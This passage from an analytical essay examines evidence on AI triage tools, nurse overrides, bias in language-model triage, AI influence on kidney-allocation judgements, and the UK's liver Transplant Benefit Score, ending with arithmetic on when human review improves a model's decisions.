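The people who evaluated the tool had also created it, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), so they had an interest in the results. A later economic study by Levin and colleagues, which shares authors with the earlier study, lists affiliations with the diagnostics companies Danaher and Radiometer. It estimated that the hospitals gained an extra $12.6 million in operating margin over half a year if most costs are fixed, or $0.9 million if costs rise with every visit. Both figures assume that the tool caused the changes.

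A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that, and this study's dates make the comparison weaker than usual. If the first department started in May 2021 and the last in April 2023, as the rollout dates suggest, the comparison at both was between a winter and the following summer. The first department's "before" period also fell in the first full winter of the Covid-19 pandemic, when many people with minor complaints were avoiding hospitals. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal trends may have confounded the results.

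The return of patients with minor complaints could explain much of the rise in low-acuity assignments. There were 7,840 more visits in the second period. If all of them had been mild cases, the low-acuity share would have risen from 23.9% to 30.4% even if nurses had judged patients exactly as before. The actual figure was 35.4%, so nurses were probably also giving similar patients lower priority than before, but this may account for perhaps only half of the rise.

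Levin and colleagues count the extra visits as a benefit of the tool, because shorter stays free up room. But they assume in their model that a 5% shorter stay makes room for about 5% more patients. Visits rose by 9.6% among patients who stayed until staff had decided where they should go next, so something else must have brought in the rest. They accept that any remaining confounding in the original study would carry over into their estimates.

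Random allocation would avoid most of these problems. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) describes a study at an Istanbul hospital that allocated 18,000 adults equally among an AI tool called Infermedica, the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with the AI than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47). This is hard to believe, because an interval that narrow implies, on a rough calculation, about 500 deaths among the 12,000 patients in those two groups, and the study had excluded everyone who arrived with unstable vital signs or needed immediate lifesaving treatment. Boğa also cautions that the study cannot firmly establish cause.

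### Nurses who agreed and nurses who did not

Taylor and colleagues also grouped the nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. They report that nurses with high agreement rates "generally outperformed the AI alone", while those with low agreement rates always did worse than the AI, in a passage quoted in *What if AI ran ER triage?*

Agreement isn't deference, since a nurse can reach the same level without looking at the screen. But the result does rule something out. If a nurse and the tool assess the same patients, any difference between their scores has to come from the patients they disagree about:

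nurse's accuracy − tool's accuracy = share of patients overridden × (nurse's accuracy on those patients − tool's accuracy on them)

Suppose the tool is right for 80 of 100 patients. One nurse overrides it 10 times and is right in 6 of those cases, while the tool was right in 3, so that nurse scores 83. Another overrides it 40 times and is right in 14 of those cases, while the tool was right in 22, so that nurse scores 72. A nurse who copied every recommendation would score 80. So the high-agreement nurses were not just copying, provided Taylor and colleagues scored them and the tool on the same patients.

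An attractive explanation is that these nurses followed the tool's recommendation for most patients and overrode it when they noticed something it didn't reflect. If so, teaching the other nurses to do the same would improve triage.

Taylor and colleagues raise the possibility that the high-agreement nurses simply had "greater clinical acumen", which would give the tool less credit. Skill alone could produce the whole pattern. For example, two nurses who never look at the screen might correctly prioritize 85% and 60% of patients, while the tool is right for 80%. If their errors are unrelated to the tool's, the better nurse and the tool will both be right for 68% of patients, and the weaker nurse and the tool for 48%. Shared mistakes could raise agreement by at most 3 percentage points for the better nurse and 8 for the weaker one. The better nurse would therefore agree with the tool more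 often and outperform it, while the weaker nurse would do worse than the tool, even though it influenced neither of them.

The two groups of nurses may also have seen different patients. A nurse who sees sprained ankles and obvious heart attacks will agree with any sensible tool, while one who sees confused elderly patients at night will disagree more often. Easier patients would explain why one group did better than the other, but not why that group did better than the tool, unless the researchers scored the tool on all patients rather than only those the group had seen.

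Low agreement could also reflect distrust of the software. According to TechTarget, UMass Memorial Health had to overcome nurses' scepticism about another triage tool, KATE AI, which it had piloted in two of its five emergency departments and was extending to the other three.

Researchers could settle part of this with existing records. The tool uses data that nurses already collected, so researchers could run it on patients from the 180 days before its introduction and see how often each nurse's unaided priority level matched the tool's. If the high-agreement nurses already matched it more often and already performed better, skill is the likely explanation. If the same nurses agreed with the tool much more once they could see its recommendation, it probably influenced them. Calculating the tool's accuracy separately for each nurse's patients would show whether some nurses had patients who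 were easier to triage.

Showing that nurses chose their overrides well requires a record of what they would have entered without the tool, which the departments did not routinely have. A department could ask nurses for a level before displaying the recommendation, or hide the recommendation for a random tenth of patients. It should also count overrides in each direction. A nurse who regularly moves patients up from level 3 to level 2 will catch more emergencies than the tool, but may also fill the urgent queue with people who could have waited.

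Taylor and colleagues conclude that it is critical to keep humans making the decisions. Their evidence supports this for nurses who usually agreed with the tool. Nurses who seldom agreed with it would have done better by accepting every recommendation, at least on the outcomes studied and if the tool's score came from the same patients. This is true whether they lacked skill, distrusted the software or misjudged when to override it.

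### Adding a nurse's forecast to a model's

In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked triage nurses at six hospitals in Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, whether each patient would be admitted, without showing them a model's prediction. They compared 46,912 yes-or-no answers from 574 nurses with the predictions of a model trained on earlier visits.

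| | Accuracy | Share of admissions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 81.6% | 64.8% |
| Model, predicting admission at 30% or more | 85.4% | 70.8% |
| Model, predicting admission at 50% or more | 86.7% | 45.3% |
| Nurse and model combined | 86.2% | not reported |

High accuracy is easy to reach here because only 19.4% of the patients were admitted. Predicting that no one would be admitted would have been correct for 80.6% of them. The comparison at the 30% threshold is more informative, because there the model correctly predicted more of the admissions than the nurses did and had fewer false alarms, about 4,200 compared with 5,400.

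Nover and colleagues found no gain from combining nurses' predictions with the model's, and inferred that the nurses' predictions added nothing. Their method of combining them was too crude to show that. The model and the nurse each had one vote, and a prediction of admission needed more than half the votes, so the combined prediction was admission only when both predicted it. A nurse could therefore cancel an admission that the model had predicted but could not add one.

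This rule discarded nurses' opinions where they might have helped most. The model gave 5,283 patients between a 30% and a 50% chance of admission, and hospitals admitted 44% of them. The combined rule predicted that all of these patients would go home, whatever the nurse thought. A better way to test whether nurses' opinions add information to the model's predictions would be to take patients with the same predicted risk and check whether hospitals more often admitted those whom the nurse expected to stay.

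The "model alone" also drew on a good deal of nursing judgement. Its inputs included the triage notes and the acuity level the nurse had just assigned, which was one of the strongest single predictors. A nurse who wrote "looks very unwell" had already influenced the model's prediction before answering the question. The tool that Taylor and colleagues studied used neither input, so its users have more to contribute.

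Predicting admission is also a different task from setting a priority. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs immediate treatment but may go home the same day, while one with a stable fracture may be certain to be admitted but able to wait. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* presents the study as showing that nurses and machine learning can work "hand in hand", but the paper itself does not settle whether a model alone would be enough.

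### A phrase in the record

Language models that read nurses' free-text notes are exposed to the way nurses describe patients as well as to what they notice. Jarrett and colleagues (2026) tested how stigmatizing information affects these models' triage decisions in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), they used records from two US hospitals to pair patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Three open-source language models chose which patient in each pair should go first. With neutral clinical information, all three picked the one who would deteriorate well over half the time.

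The researchers then added a single detail to that patient's summary. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports the results of 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent user of the emergency department turned the choice away from them in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and had some harmful effect with every model and both hospitals' records. A history of psychiatric emergencies turned the choice away from them in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

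Those percentages are the worst results among the models, and some of the changes may have little to do with stigma. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), mentioning multiple recent emergency visits changed 7.1% of one model's triage decisions, and mentioning that the patient had made no visits in six months changed 6.5%. Most of the changes in both cases lowered the patient's priority. Almost any detail added to a record can change a language model's answer, so the effect of a stigmatising detail needs to be compared with that of an innocuous one.

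Jarrett and colleagues compared stigmatising phrases with neutral ones, and the stigmatising version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. However, some pairs differ in more than tone. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describe patients in different medical situations, so the difference between the two phrases does not measure the effect of wording alone. If anything, recent injection is a reason for more concern, which makes a drop in priority harder to defend.

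No nurse saw these models' choices, so the study did not test whether a person would have caught the errors. A nurse might have missed them, because human staff also tend to take patients less seriously once someone has labelled them "frequent flyers", according to UT Southwestern. A nurse who shares the model's bias will find its recommendation reasonable, and if the screen displays only a level, the nurse will not see that a phrase in the notes lowered it. Conventional models may have the same bias. The Mount Sinai model used the number of earlier emergency visits and the triage notes, and the Yale and Johns Hopkins tool uses a list of current medical problems, which can include a psychiatric diagnosis.

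### When the tool was wrong

The field studies say little about the cases that matter most for over-reliance. A patient who later needed critical care could have passed through triage in four ways:

| | Nurse entered level 1 or 2 | Nurse entered level 3, 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended level 1 or 2 | Both recognised the emergency | Nurse rejected good advice |
| Tool recommended level 3, 4 or 5 | Nurse corrected the tool | Both missed the emergency |

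After the tool was introduced, nurses missed 16.9% of critical-care patients. This overall rate does not separate the patients the tool had flagged from those it had also missed. Following the tool more would help if nurses mostly rejected good advice, but not if the tool mostly missed the same patients they did.

Nurses who agreed with the tool less often lost more by overriding it than they gained, which suggests that rejecting good advice was a real problem. Over-reliance is harder to identify. Those cases fall in the bottom right-hand cell, but so do patients whom the nurse would have missed anyway. Similarly, many of the dermatologists who gave the same wrong answer as their AI had chosen it before seeing the AI's answer. Separating over-reliance from the nurse's own errors requires either the nurse's judgement before seeing the recommendation or a comparison group.

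How far a patient was misplaced also matters. Departments often send patients at levels 4 and 5 to a fast-track area without beds, so a critically ill patient at level 4 may be in more danger than one at level 3. The share of critically ill patients placed in level 1 or 2 doesn't distinguish between these errors, since it counts both as missed. There were over 12,000 more low-acuity assignments than before, so the number of critically ill patients among the low-acuity assignments would be a useful measure of safety.

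Taylor and colleagues checked the nurses' priority levels against deaths and intensive-care admissions, but did not establish whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* calls for more research on how such tools affect patients once hospitals are using them. Hiding the recommendation for randomly chosen patients would also show whether patients whose urgency the tool underestimates do worse when the nurse can see its recommendation, without exposing anyone to deliberately wrong advice.

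## Can a prediction change people's views on who should come first?

It is a question of values whether a mother of three should get a kidney before a childless patient who would live longer with it, so if people defer to software on it, no one can use hospital records to check whether they were wrong. Experiments can at least measure whether the software changes people's choices, and by how much.

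### Telling people what they care about

Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked members of the US public to choose between pairs of 40-year-old patients who needed the same kidney. One patient would live longer with it, and the other had more children to support. The patient who didn't receive it would probably die within a year. Participants also read a message saying that an AI had found they cared about either life expectancy or dependants. There was no AI, and the researchers picked each participant's message at random.

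In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices, read the message and made the same choices again in a new order. The message had no detectable effect. Chan and colleagues suspect that people had already settled on a rule, which was easy because one patient in every pair had 20 years to live and no dependants.

In the next two experiments, the researchers showed the message before the choices and varied the patients more. The 322 participants in the second experiment first rated statements about issues such as whether race should matter, to give the supposed AI something to analyse. In the third, some of the 369 participants read that the finding came from a test by "expert psychologists". The table shows how often people chose the patient who would live longer.

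| Message | Second experiment, AI | Second experiment, AI, then asked if they agreed | Third experiment, AI | Third experiment, psychologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You care more about life expectancy" | 56% | 56% | 45% | 60% |
| "You care more about dependants" | 40% | 49% | 42% | 42% |
| No message | 45% | 45% | 40% | 40% |

In the second experiment, people who read the AI's life-expectancy message chose the patient expected to live longer 11 points more often than people who read no message (p = 0.056). That test looked only for a rise, and a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. In the third experiment, the AI's message raised the share by only five points (p = 0.15), to 45%, the same as in the second experiment's no-message group. When the same message came from psychologists, the rise was 20 points (p < 0.001), clearly larger than the AI's (p = 0.01).

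The groups were too small to estimate the effect of the AI's life-expectancy message precisely. Chan and colleagues' figures for people who agreed and disagreed with the message imply a standard deviation of about 36 points between participants. The paper also reports standard deviations of 10 to 13 points for whole groups, but those don't fit its p-values. With a standard deviation of 36 points, the true effect could be anywhere from −1 to 23 points in the second experiment and from −6 to 16 in the third.

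This is very weak evidence that people defer to AI about values. The only clear effect came from the psychologists, and Chan and colleagues note that the word "expert" may explain it. The dependants message never moved choices significantly in its own direction. The messages described the participant rather than recommending a patient. Someone who believed the description could still weigh up every pair of patients, so even a large effect would not have shown that people replace their own choice with an AI's.

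A more worrying side result suggests that roughly four in ten people would have accepted either of two opposite descriptions of their own priorities. In the second experiment, the researchers asked some participants whether they agreed with the message, before they had chosen between any patients. Of those who read that they cared more about life expectancy, 49 out of 67 agreed, as did 46 out of 67 of those who read the opposite. (Elsewhere the paper puts the first group at 60 people, so the exact share is uncertain.) Because the messages were assigned at random, the two shares would add up to about 100% at most if everyone could accept only one description, but they add up to 142%.

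### Advice about what is right

In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2021) gave people a direct moral verdict instead of a description of themselves. They analysed answers from 1,593 US residents, who each chose between a friend and a stranger. In one scenario, participants drew up a list of people to receive donated kidneys and could give the next place to either the friend or the stranger. The other scenarios were about hiring someone and raiding a suspicious company. An adviser said either that favouring the friend was ethically acceptable or that it was not, and participants knew nobody would learn whether they had followed the advice.

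When the adviser was an algorithm that imitated impartial people, 34% of participants favoured the friend after hearing that this was acceptable, compared with 20% after hearing that it was not. With an impartial human adviser, the shares were 43% and 23%, and the difference between the two advisers could easily be due to chance. Even when participants read that nobody knew what the algorithm based its advice on, the shares were 32% and 21%.

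In the last experiment, the adviser was either a convicted criminal or an algorithm that imitated convicted criminals. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 to 100. The criminal's advice moved the average by less than two points, and the algorithm's moved it by 17.5. Participants apparently discounted the criminal's advice but not the algorithm's. However, Krügel and colleagues ran the human version after the algorithm version instead of randomly assigning participants to one or the other, so the two groups may have differed.

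These results are better evidence than Chan's that AI can influence moral choices, although most participants chose the stranger whatever the advice. The evidence is weaker for kidneys, because in that version of the story the algorithm of unknown origin made little difference, and the researchers had planned for only about 50 people in each condition. Most people also recognise favouring a friend as a temptation, whereas a surgeon who must choose between two strangers with good claims may have a weaker view and so might be easier to sway. Because every group received advice, it is unclear whether "acceptable" encouraged people to help the friend or "unacceptable" discouraged them.

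Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow such advice because it relieves them of a painful decision. But *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people often rated moral advice from language models as more balanced or empathetic than human advice, yet remained unwilling to hand moral authority to a machine.

To compare language models' moral choices with people's, Dickerson and colleagues gave several models 14 kidney allocation choices from an earlier survey of people, 60 times each. The models generally shared people's preference for younger patients and lighter drinkers, but differed from people over dependants. When two patients differed only in their number of dependants, most people chose the one with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the one with fewer. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models chose as people did in that case, but not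 when the patients also differed in age and drinking. These models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may choose differently.

The models' answers also varied less than people's. About 17% of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of the answers from each of eight models, and the models rarely chose to flip a coin. Part of this gap comes from comparing many different people with repeated runs of one model, since a single surgeon with firm views would look just as uniform. But a hospital that installs one model applies one set of values to every patient, whereas ten surgeons would each apply their own. A surgeon who sees a firm answer also can't tell from it that one person in six would have chosen the other patient. Retraining the models on a small number of human choices brought their answers closer to people's and made them express indecision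 more often, though still not in the same cases as people.

### A model of the surgeon's own values

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose a model built from a surgeon's own judgements, which might avoid importing someone else's values. Sinnott-Armstrong also worked on the experiments with Chan. They describe a surgeon who was called at 3 a.m. after a car crash had killed a donor. He had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others.

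Their argument for helping him with a model runs roughly as follows:

1. Ignorance, forgetfulness, confusion, strong emotion and bias distort moral judgements, and a surgeon at 3 a.m. is exposed to all of them.
2. Surgeons already regard these influences as sources of error, so a correction for them applies the surgeon's own standards.
3. What people would judge if they were informed, rational and impartial is evidence of what is right.
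4. A model can learn how a surgeon weighs patients' claims from hundreds of choices the surgeon has made in calmer conditions.
5. Researchers can adjust the model so that it predicts what the surgeon would choose without the distortions.
6. The surgeon therefore has reason to be more confident if the model's prediction matches the 3 a.m. choice, and to stop and reflect if it doesn't.

The surgeon still makes the decision. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest that a surgeon who finds a mismatch might also consult a hospital ethics committee, if there is time.

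In the usual US procedure, the match run ranks patients and the surgeon accepts or refuses the organ for a particular one, so the surgeon's story doesn't fit. It fits some British liver transplants better. The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains that when a donor has died because their heart stopped, the liver goes to the nearest transplant centre and the doctors there choose the patient.

Few people would deny that tiredness and favouritism distort judgement, or that surgeons would want to avoid them. The claim about informed and impartial judgement comes from ideal observer theory, a tradition in moral philosophy. Some of its supporters hold that an act is wrong because an informed and impartial observer would disapprove of it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg need only the weaker claim that this disapproval is evidence that the act is wrong, which people with very different moral theories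 can accept.

Learning the surgeon's values is harder. The plan is to ask the public and clinicians which facts about a patient should count, then tidy the list and test it on new people. Participants will then choose between patients whose claims conflict. In early surveys, the vast majority of respondents said race, gender, religion and wealth should not count, and almost all said urgency, waiting time and the likelihood of success should. They disagreed about criminal records, mental health and dependants.

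Even a short list produces too many combinations to ask about. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 possible patients and more than half a million pairs, while a surgeon might have the patience for a few hundred. The model has to fill in the rest by assuming some regular pattern. A common method adds up weighted points for each patient and turns the difference into a probability:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's points − B's points))

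Suppose a model based on a surgeon's past choices gives 0.1 points for each extra year of life and 0.4 for each dependant. Patient A would live 15 years and has no dependants, so A scores 1.5 points. Patient B would live 5 years and has four dependants, so B scores 2.1. The model predicts a 35% chance that the surgeon will choose A. But if the surgeon cares whether a patient has any dependants and not how many, B should score only 0.9, and the chance of choosing A is 65%. The model would have reversed the surgeon's preference because it weighted four dependants four times as heavily as one.

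People do seem to think in this less regular way. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. Ten used thresholds or other rules that made a fact matter only within a certain range. Some ignored most of the facts to make the choice manageable, and some awarded points. Four changed a view they had expressed earlier in the interview. Six were unsure of their decisions, and some of these said more information about the patients might change their minds. Thirteen thought AI might be useful in these decisions, but 17 wanted it used cautiously with substantial human oversight.

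Twenty interviews are too few to show how common each habit is, and surgeons who make such decisions professionally may have steadier views than members of the public. A more flexible model could also learn thresholds from enough choices, but not a settled preference that the person doesn't have. Sinnott-Armstrong also co-wrote this study, so some of the best evidence of the difficulty comes from researchers who want the approach to work.

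A rough calculation shows how accurate the model would have to be. Suppose a rested, informed surgeon picks the patient they would endorse after full reflection in 85% of cases, and the same surgeon at 3 a.m. does so in 70%. If the model's errors are unrelated to the surgeon's, it has to predict the rested choice correctly about 79% of the time to match the tired surgeon. A model may reach that accuracy across all pairs of patients. It will be harder to reach when the patients' claims are close, which is when a surgeon most wants help. Keswani and colleagues cite research in which models of this kind performed badly on difficult dilemmas. A less accurate model could still usefully prompt the surgeon to look at the charts again.

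The adjustment for ignorance and bias is the least certain step. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg draw on US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers could vary how much information surgeons get, or how many facts they have to compare, and measure how their choices change. But a surgeon who gives weight to a patient's drinking only when nine facts are on the screen may be confused, or may have noticed that drinking matters in combination with something else. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that these are hard to tell apart, and researchers could not use patient outcomes to find out whether they had guessed wrong. The two also concede that they have not tested all of their suggestions.

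Agreement between the surgeon and the model also doesn't show that a choice is right. If the surgeon underrates older patients at noon as well as at 3 a.m., a model trained on his decisions will underrate them too, unless someone has identified and removed the bias. The model's agreement then shows only that the choice is typical of him. Much of what went wrong at 3 a.m. happened because the surgeon didn't know the relevant facts, and a one-page summary of each patient's chart would have supplied them without any model of his values.

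### Whether the model would change those values

The proposal assumes that the surgeon has values the model can learn, and that seeing the model's output doesn't change them. But a surgeon who reads "on reflection, you would choose patient B" might come to believe it. The surgeon can check a predicted survival time against the chart, but can check a claim about their own values only by thinking it over, while tired and in a hurry. The claim also has unusual authority, because rejecting it means rejecting what is supposedly their own better judgement.

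Retraining could then hide the change. Suppose that in 100 close cases a surgeon would have favoured the younger patient 50 times, but a faulty model predicts that the surgeon would do so 60 times. The surgeon defers to the model in some of these cases, favours the younger patient 55 times and gradually comes to see this as their own view. After the hospital retrains the model on these choices, the model predicts 55. This matches what the surgeon now does, so a test of the model's accuracy would show no error.

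There is little evidence that a prediction would change people's views on who should come first. Chan's AI messages barely changed people's choices, and had no detectable effect on people who had already made ten decisions. A surgeon who had made hundreds of practice choices might be even harder to influence. But Chan's participants read only one message each, while a surgeon might use the model for years. Many people who had not yet made any choices also accepted a random description of their values. In experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, which Chan and colleagues cite, people read a false report of their own political opinions. The report affected their opinions for longer when they had explained the position it attributed to them. A hospital that required surgeons to justify each choice in writing might therefore strengthen the influence of a mistaken output instead of exposing the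 mistake.

A change of values can be reasonable. Four of Keswani's 20 participants changed their minds just by talking the choices through, and a model might show a surgeon that they had been giving drinking more weight than they could defend. The concern is that a surgeon might adopt a view because the model's prediction said they already held it, and not because they had a reason to. A model that is never updated would keep predicting from opinions that surgeons have since changed, but one that is regularly retrained on their decisions would be learning partly from the effects of its own predictions.

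Researchers could use invented patients to test whether predictions influence a surgeon's views. They could show the surgeon predictions from a model trained on a colleague's choices, say that they came from the surgeon's own model, and see whether the surgeon accepts them just as readily. If so, the surgeon's acceptance of their own model's predictions would not show that it had captured their values. Hospitals could also train the model only on choices that surgeons made without seeing its output, and ask surgeons to repeat some of those choices every year to see whether they drift.

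Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg discuss a related worry, that relying on such models would erode people's skill at moral judgement and make the models' mistakes hard to detect. They call these dangers "overblown" and think the benefits outweigh them, but offer no data. They compare the models to satellite navigation, which drivers often rightly trust over their own instincts. But a surgeon who follows a bad prediction of their own values can't discover the mistake the way a driver does, by ending up in the wrong street.

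### What the UK's liver score predicts

Software can also decide who comes first before any surgeon forms a view. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* has matched livers to patients across the UK since 2018. It covers most livers from donors who died of a brain injury. For each liver, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for the adults on the waiting list, and the liver goes to the patient with the highest score if their doctors think it suitable. Children and patients with sudden liver failure are on separate lists. According to a BMJ blog post, the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

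The British Liver Trust describes three goals that the health service considered: need, utility and benefit. A scheme based on need gives priority to the patients most likely to die without a transplant, and one based on utility favours those who would live longest after one. The health service chose benefit, the difference between how long a patient would live with a transplant and without one. Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that calculating benefit takes two statistical models, one for survival on the waiting list and one for survival after a transplant.

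The score counts only the first five years. Suppose that three patients could use the same liver, and that all of them would die within five years without it:

| Patient | Expected years without a transplant | Expected years with one, counting only the next five | Expected years with one, counting a whole life |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, aged 60 | 0.3 | 3.5 | 6 |
| B, aged 65 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 12 |
| C, aged 35 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 30 |

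The same forecasts put different patients first depending on what is calculated from them. Ranking by need puts A first, because A would die soonest. Ranking by utility puts C first. Ranking by benefit over five years puts B first, with a gain of 3.6 years, compared with 3.2 for A and 2.1 for C. Ranking by benefit over a whole life would put C first, with a gain of 27.5 years.

The five-year limit also makes the scheme less of a compromise than its name suggests. Doctors list only patients they expect to live at least five years after a transplant, so the predicted years with a transplant cannot differ very much between patients once the count stops at five. Most of the difference in scores must therefore come from how soon each patient would die without one. As a result, a score designed to measure benefit behaves rather like a measure of need, and patients predicted to die sooner, who are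 often older, move ahead.

The limit was set because longer-term results were not available when the scheme began, according to PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement from seven patient groups. Nobody had to decide that a 65-year-old should come before a 35-year-old, but the review argues that the limit underestimates the benefit for younger people. Removing the limit would instead put older patients at a lasting disadvantage. It would also rely on forecasts decades ahead, and the British Liver Trust says that doctors already find it difficult to predict survival after a transplant.

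TechInformed, citing a BBC report, says that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. The gap alone doesn't show unfairness, because a scheme that puts urgent patients first will leave those who can safely wait waiting longer. The more serious charge is that very ill young patients also rank too low. The patient groups quote a modelling study which found that the predicted benefit for some older patients, even ones too well to qualify for the list, exceeded that for many younger patients with severe disease. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write that some younger patients seem unable to get a transplant however ill they become. They treat the case as an example of how a seemingly minor technical decision can lead to deaths, and ask whether health systems should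 use such algorithms for liver matching at all.

Doctors have objected to how the score works as well as to its goal. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, argued that patients and clinicians must be able to understand the basis of allocation decisions. NHS Blood and Transplant recorded that, by 2020, the scheme's own monitoring committee had raised concerns about the number of offers going to patients with liver cancer. The health service updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022.

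Transplants are also meant to do more than extend survival. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease that scars the bile ducts and often begins in a person's twenties or thirties. Some patients in the joint statement describe years of constant itching, repeated infections or exhaustion. One had planned how to end their life if their condition got any worse. Such suffering does not raise a patient's score if the score is based only on survival.

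agediscrimination.info gives the health service's reply to the figures on waiting times, which was that it has to make tough choices to save as many lives as possible. There is some support for this. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years, while survival after transplantation did not suffer. But the scheme changed two things at once. Before 2018, livers went to centres by geographical zone, and each centre then chose a patient according to need. National sharing could have saved lives whatever score the health service used, so the fall in deaths cannot tell us whether benefit was a better goal than need.

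The BMJ post defends algorithms more generally, arguing that they force people to state their values and decide how much weight to give each one. Surgeons who chose patients privately within each zone did not have to do that. But patients can argue with those values only if they can see them, and the patient groups complained that the weight given to each fact was unclear. They asked for an independent review and a public explanation of the calculation.

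Some doctors seem to have kept their own view of who should come first. The patient group PSC Support calls the livers that centres allocate themselves a "lifeline" for some of its members, because clinicians can use them to make up for the low priority the national score gives these patients. This is the group's account, not a measurement. If it is accurate, these clinicians did not adopt the score's priorities even after years of working with it, and they departed from them where the rules allowed.

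The health service has since reviewed the scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS* statement of September 2025 describes draft recommendations for a score based on need, which would combine the risk of death with measures of quality of life and other clinical facts. Age would no longer count as an unadjusted factor. Patients could appeal against their priority, and a tool would let people calculate scores. According to the draft, there are few validated ways to measure quality of life for this purpose, so part of the new score would depend on measures that researchers have yet to develop.

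Manas (2025) announced in the December *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe appears to be the co-author of the 2023 letter criticising the score. The old scheme has remained in use. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy that took effect in October 2025, includes it, and in July 2026 the health service's website still described the Transplant Benefit Score as its way of ranking patients. According to a paper for NHS Blood and Transplant's liver advisory group, work is under way to examine the impact of the review's recommendations.

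## When does a human's power to override improve decisions?

Suppose a triage model assigns the correct level to 850 of 1,000 patients, and a nurse reviews every recommendation. The nurse corrects 40% of the model's 150 errors, or 60 cases, but also wrongly overturns 10% of its correct recommendations, or 85 cases. That leaves 825 patients with the correct level, 25 fewer than with the model alone. At that rate of catching errors, the nurse's review improves on the model only if the nurse overturns fewer than 60 of the 850 correct recommendations, or about 7%.

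### The break-even point

Let *p* be the share of cases the model gets right, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The change in accuracy is (1 − p)c − pf, so review helps only if:

f < c × (1 − p) / p

As the model improves, it leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to spoil. For a reviewer who always catches 40% of errors, the limit falls quickly:

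| Model's accuracy | Errors caught per 1,000 cases | Correct outputs the reviewer can spoil before doing net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 160 | 26.7% |
| 75% | 100 | 13.3% |
| 85% | 60 | 7.1% |
| 95% | 20 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 4 | 0.4% |

A reviewer who improves on a mediocre model's decisions can make a good model's decisions worse without behaving any differently. Participants in the nurses' pilot study rejected half of the AI's wrong recommendations and failed to accept 16% of the right ones. They improved on the AI because it was right in only 48% of cases. If they reviewed a model that was right 85% of the time in the same way, then in every 1,000 cases they would correct 75 wrong decisions and turn about 140 right ones into wrong ones. They would probably come to trust a better model more, but they would have to cut their wrong rejections by almost half just to match the model's accuracy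 on its own.

A hospital can check the condition without knowing the model's overall accuracy, by comparing how many wrong predictions overrides correct with how many right ones they make wrong. In the opening example, overrides correct 60 cases and make 85 wrong. With five acuity levels, some overrides also replace one wrong level with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

### When some errors cost more than others

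Missing an emergency is worse than raising a needless alarm. If the errors a reviewer catches are on average *k* times as harmful as the errors the reviewer introduces, the limit on *f* is *k* times as high. If *k* is 5, the nurse in the opening example could overturn up to 35% of correct recommendations and still do more good than harm.

But *k* depends on which errors the reviewer catches and which the reviewer makes. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients are emergencies, and the model misses 30 of them and raises 120 needless alarms among the others. Two nurses each correct 60 errors and spoil 85 correct recommendations:

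| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies corrected | 12 | 3 |
| Needless alarms corrected | 48 | 57 |
| Emergencies wrongly downgraded | 7 | 7 |
| Needless alarms added | 78 | 78 |

Nurse A finds five more emergencies than the model alone but raises 30 more false alarms, so the review is worthwhile if missing an emergency is more than six times as bad as a false alarm. Nurse B misses four more emergencies than the model and raises 21 more false alarms, so the review makes decisions worse however the two errors are weighted. The two nurses would score the same if they were judged only on how many triage levels they got right.

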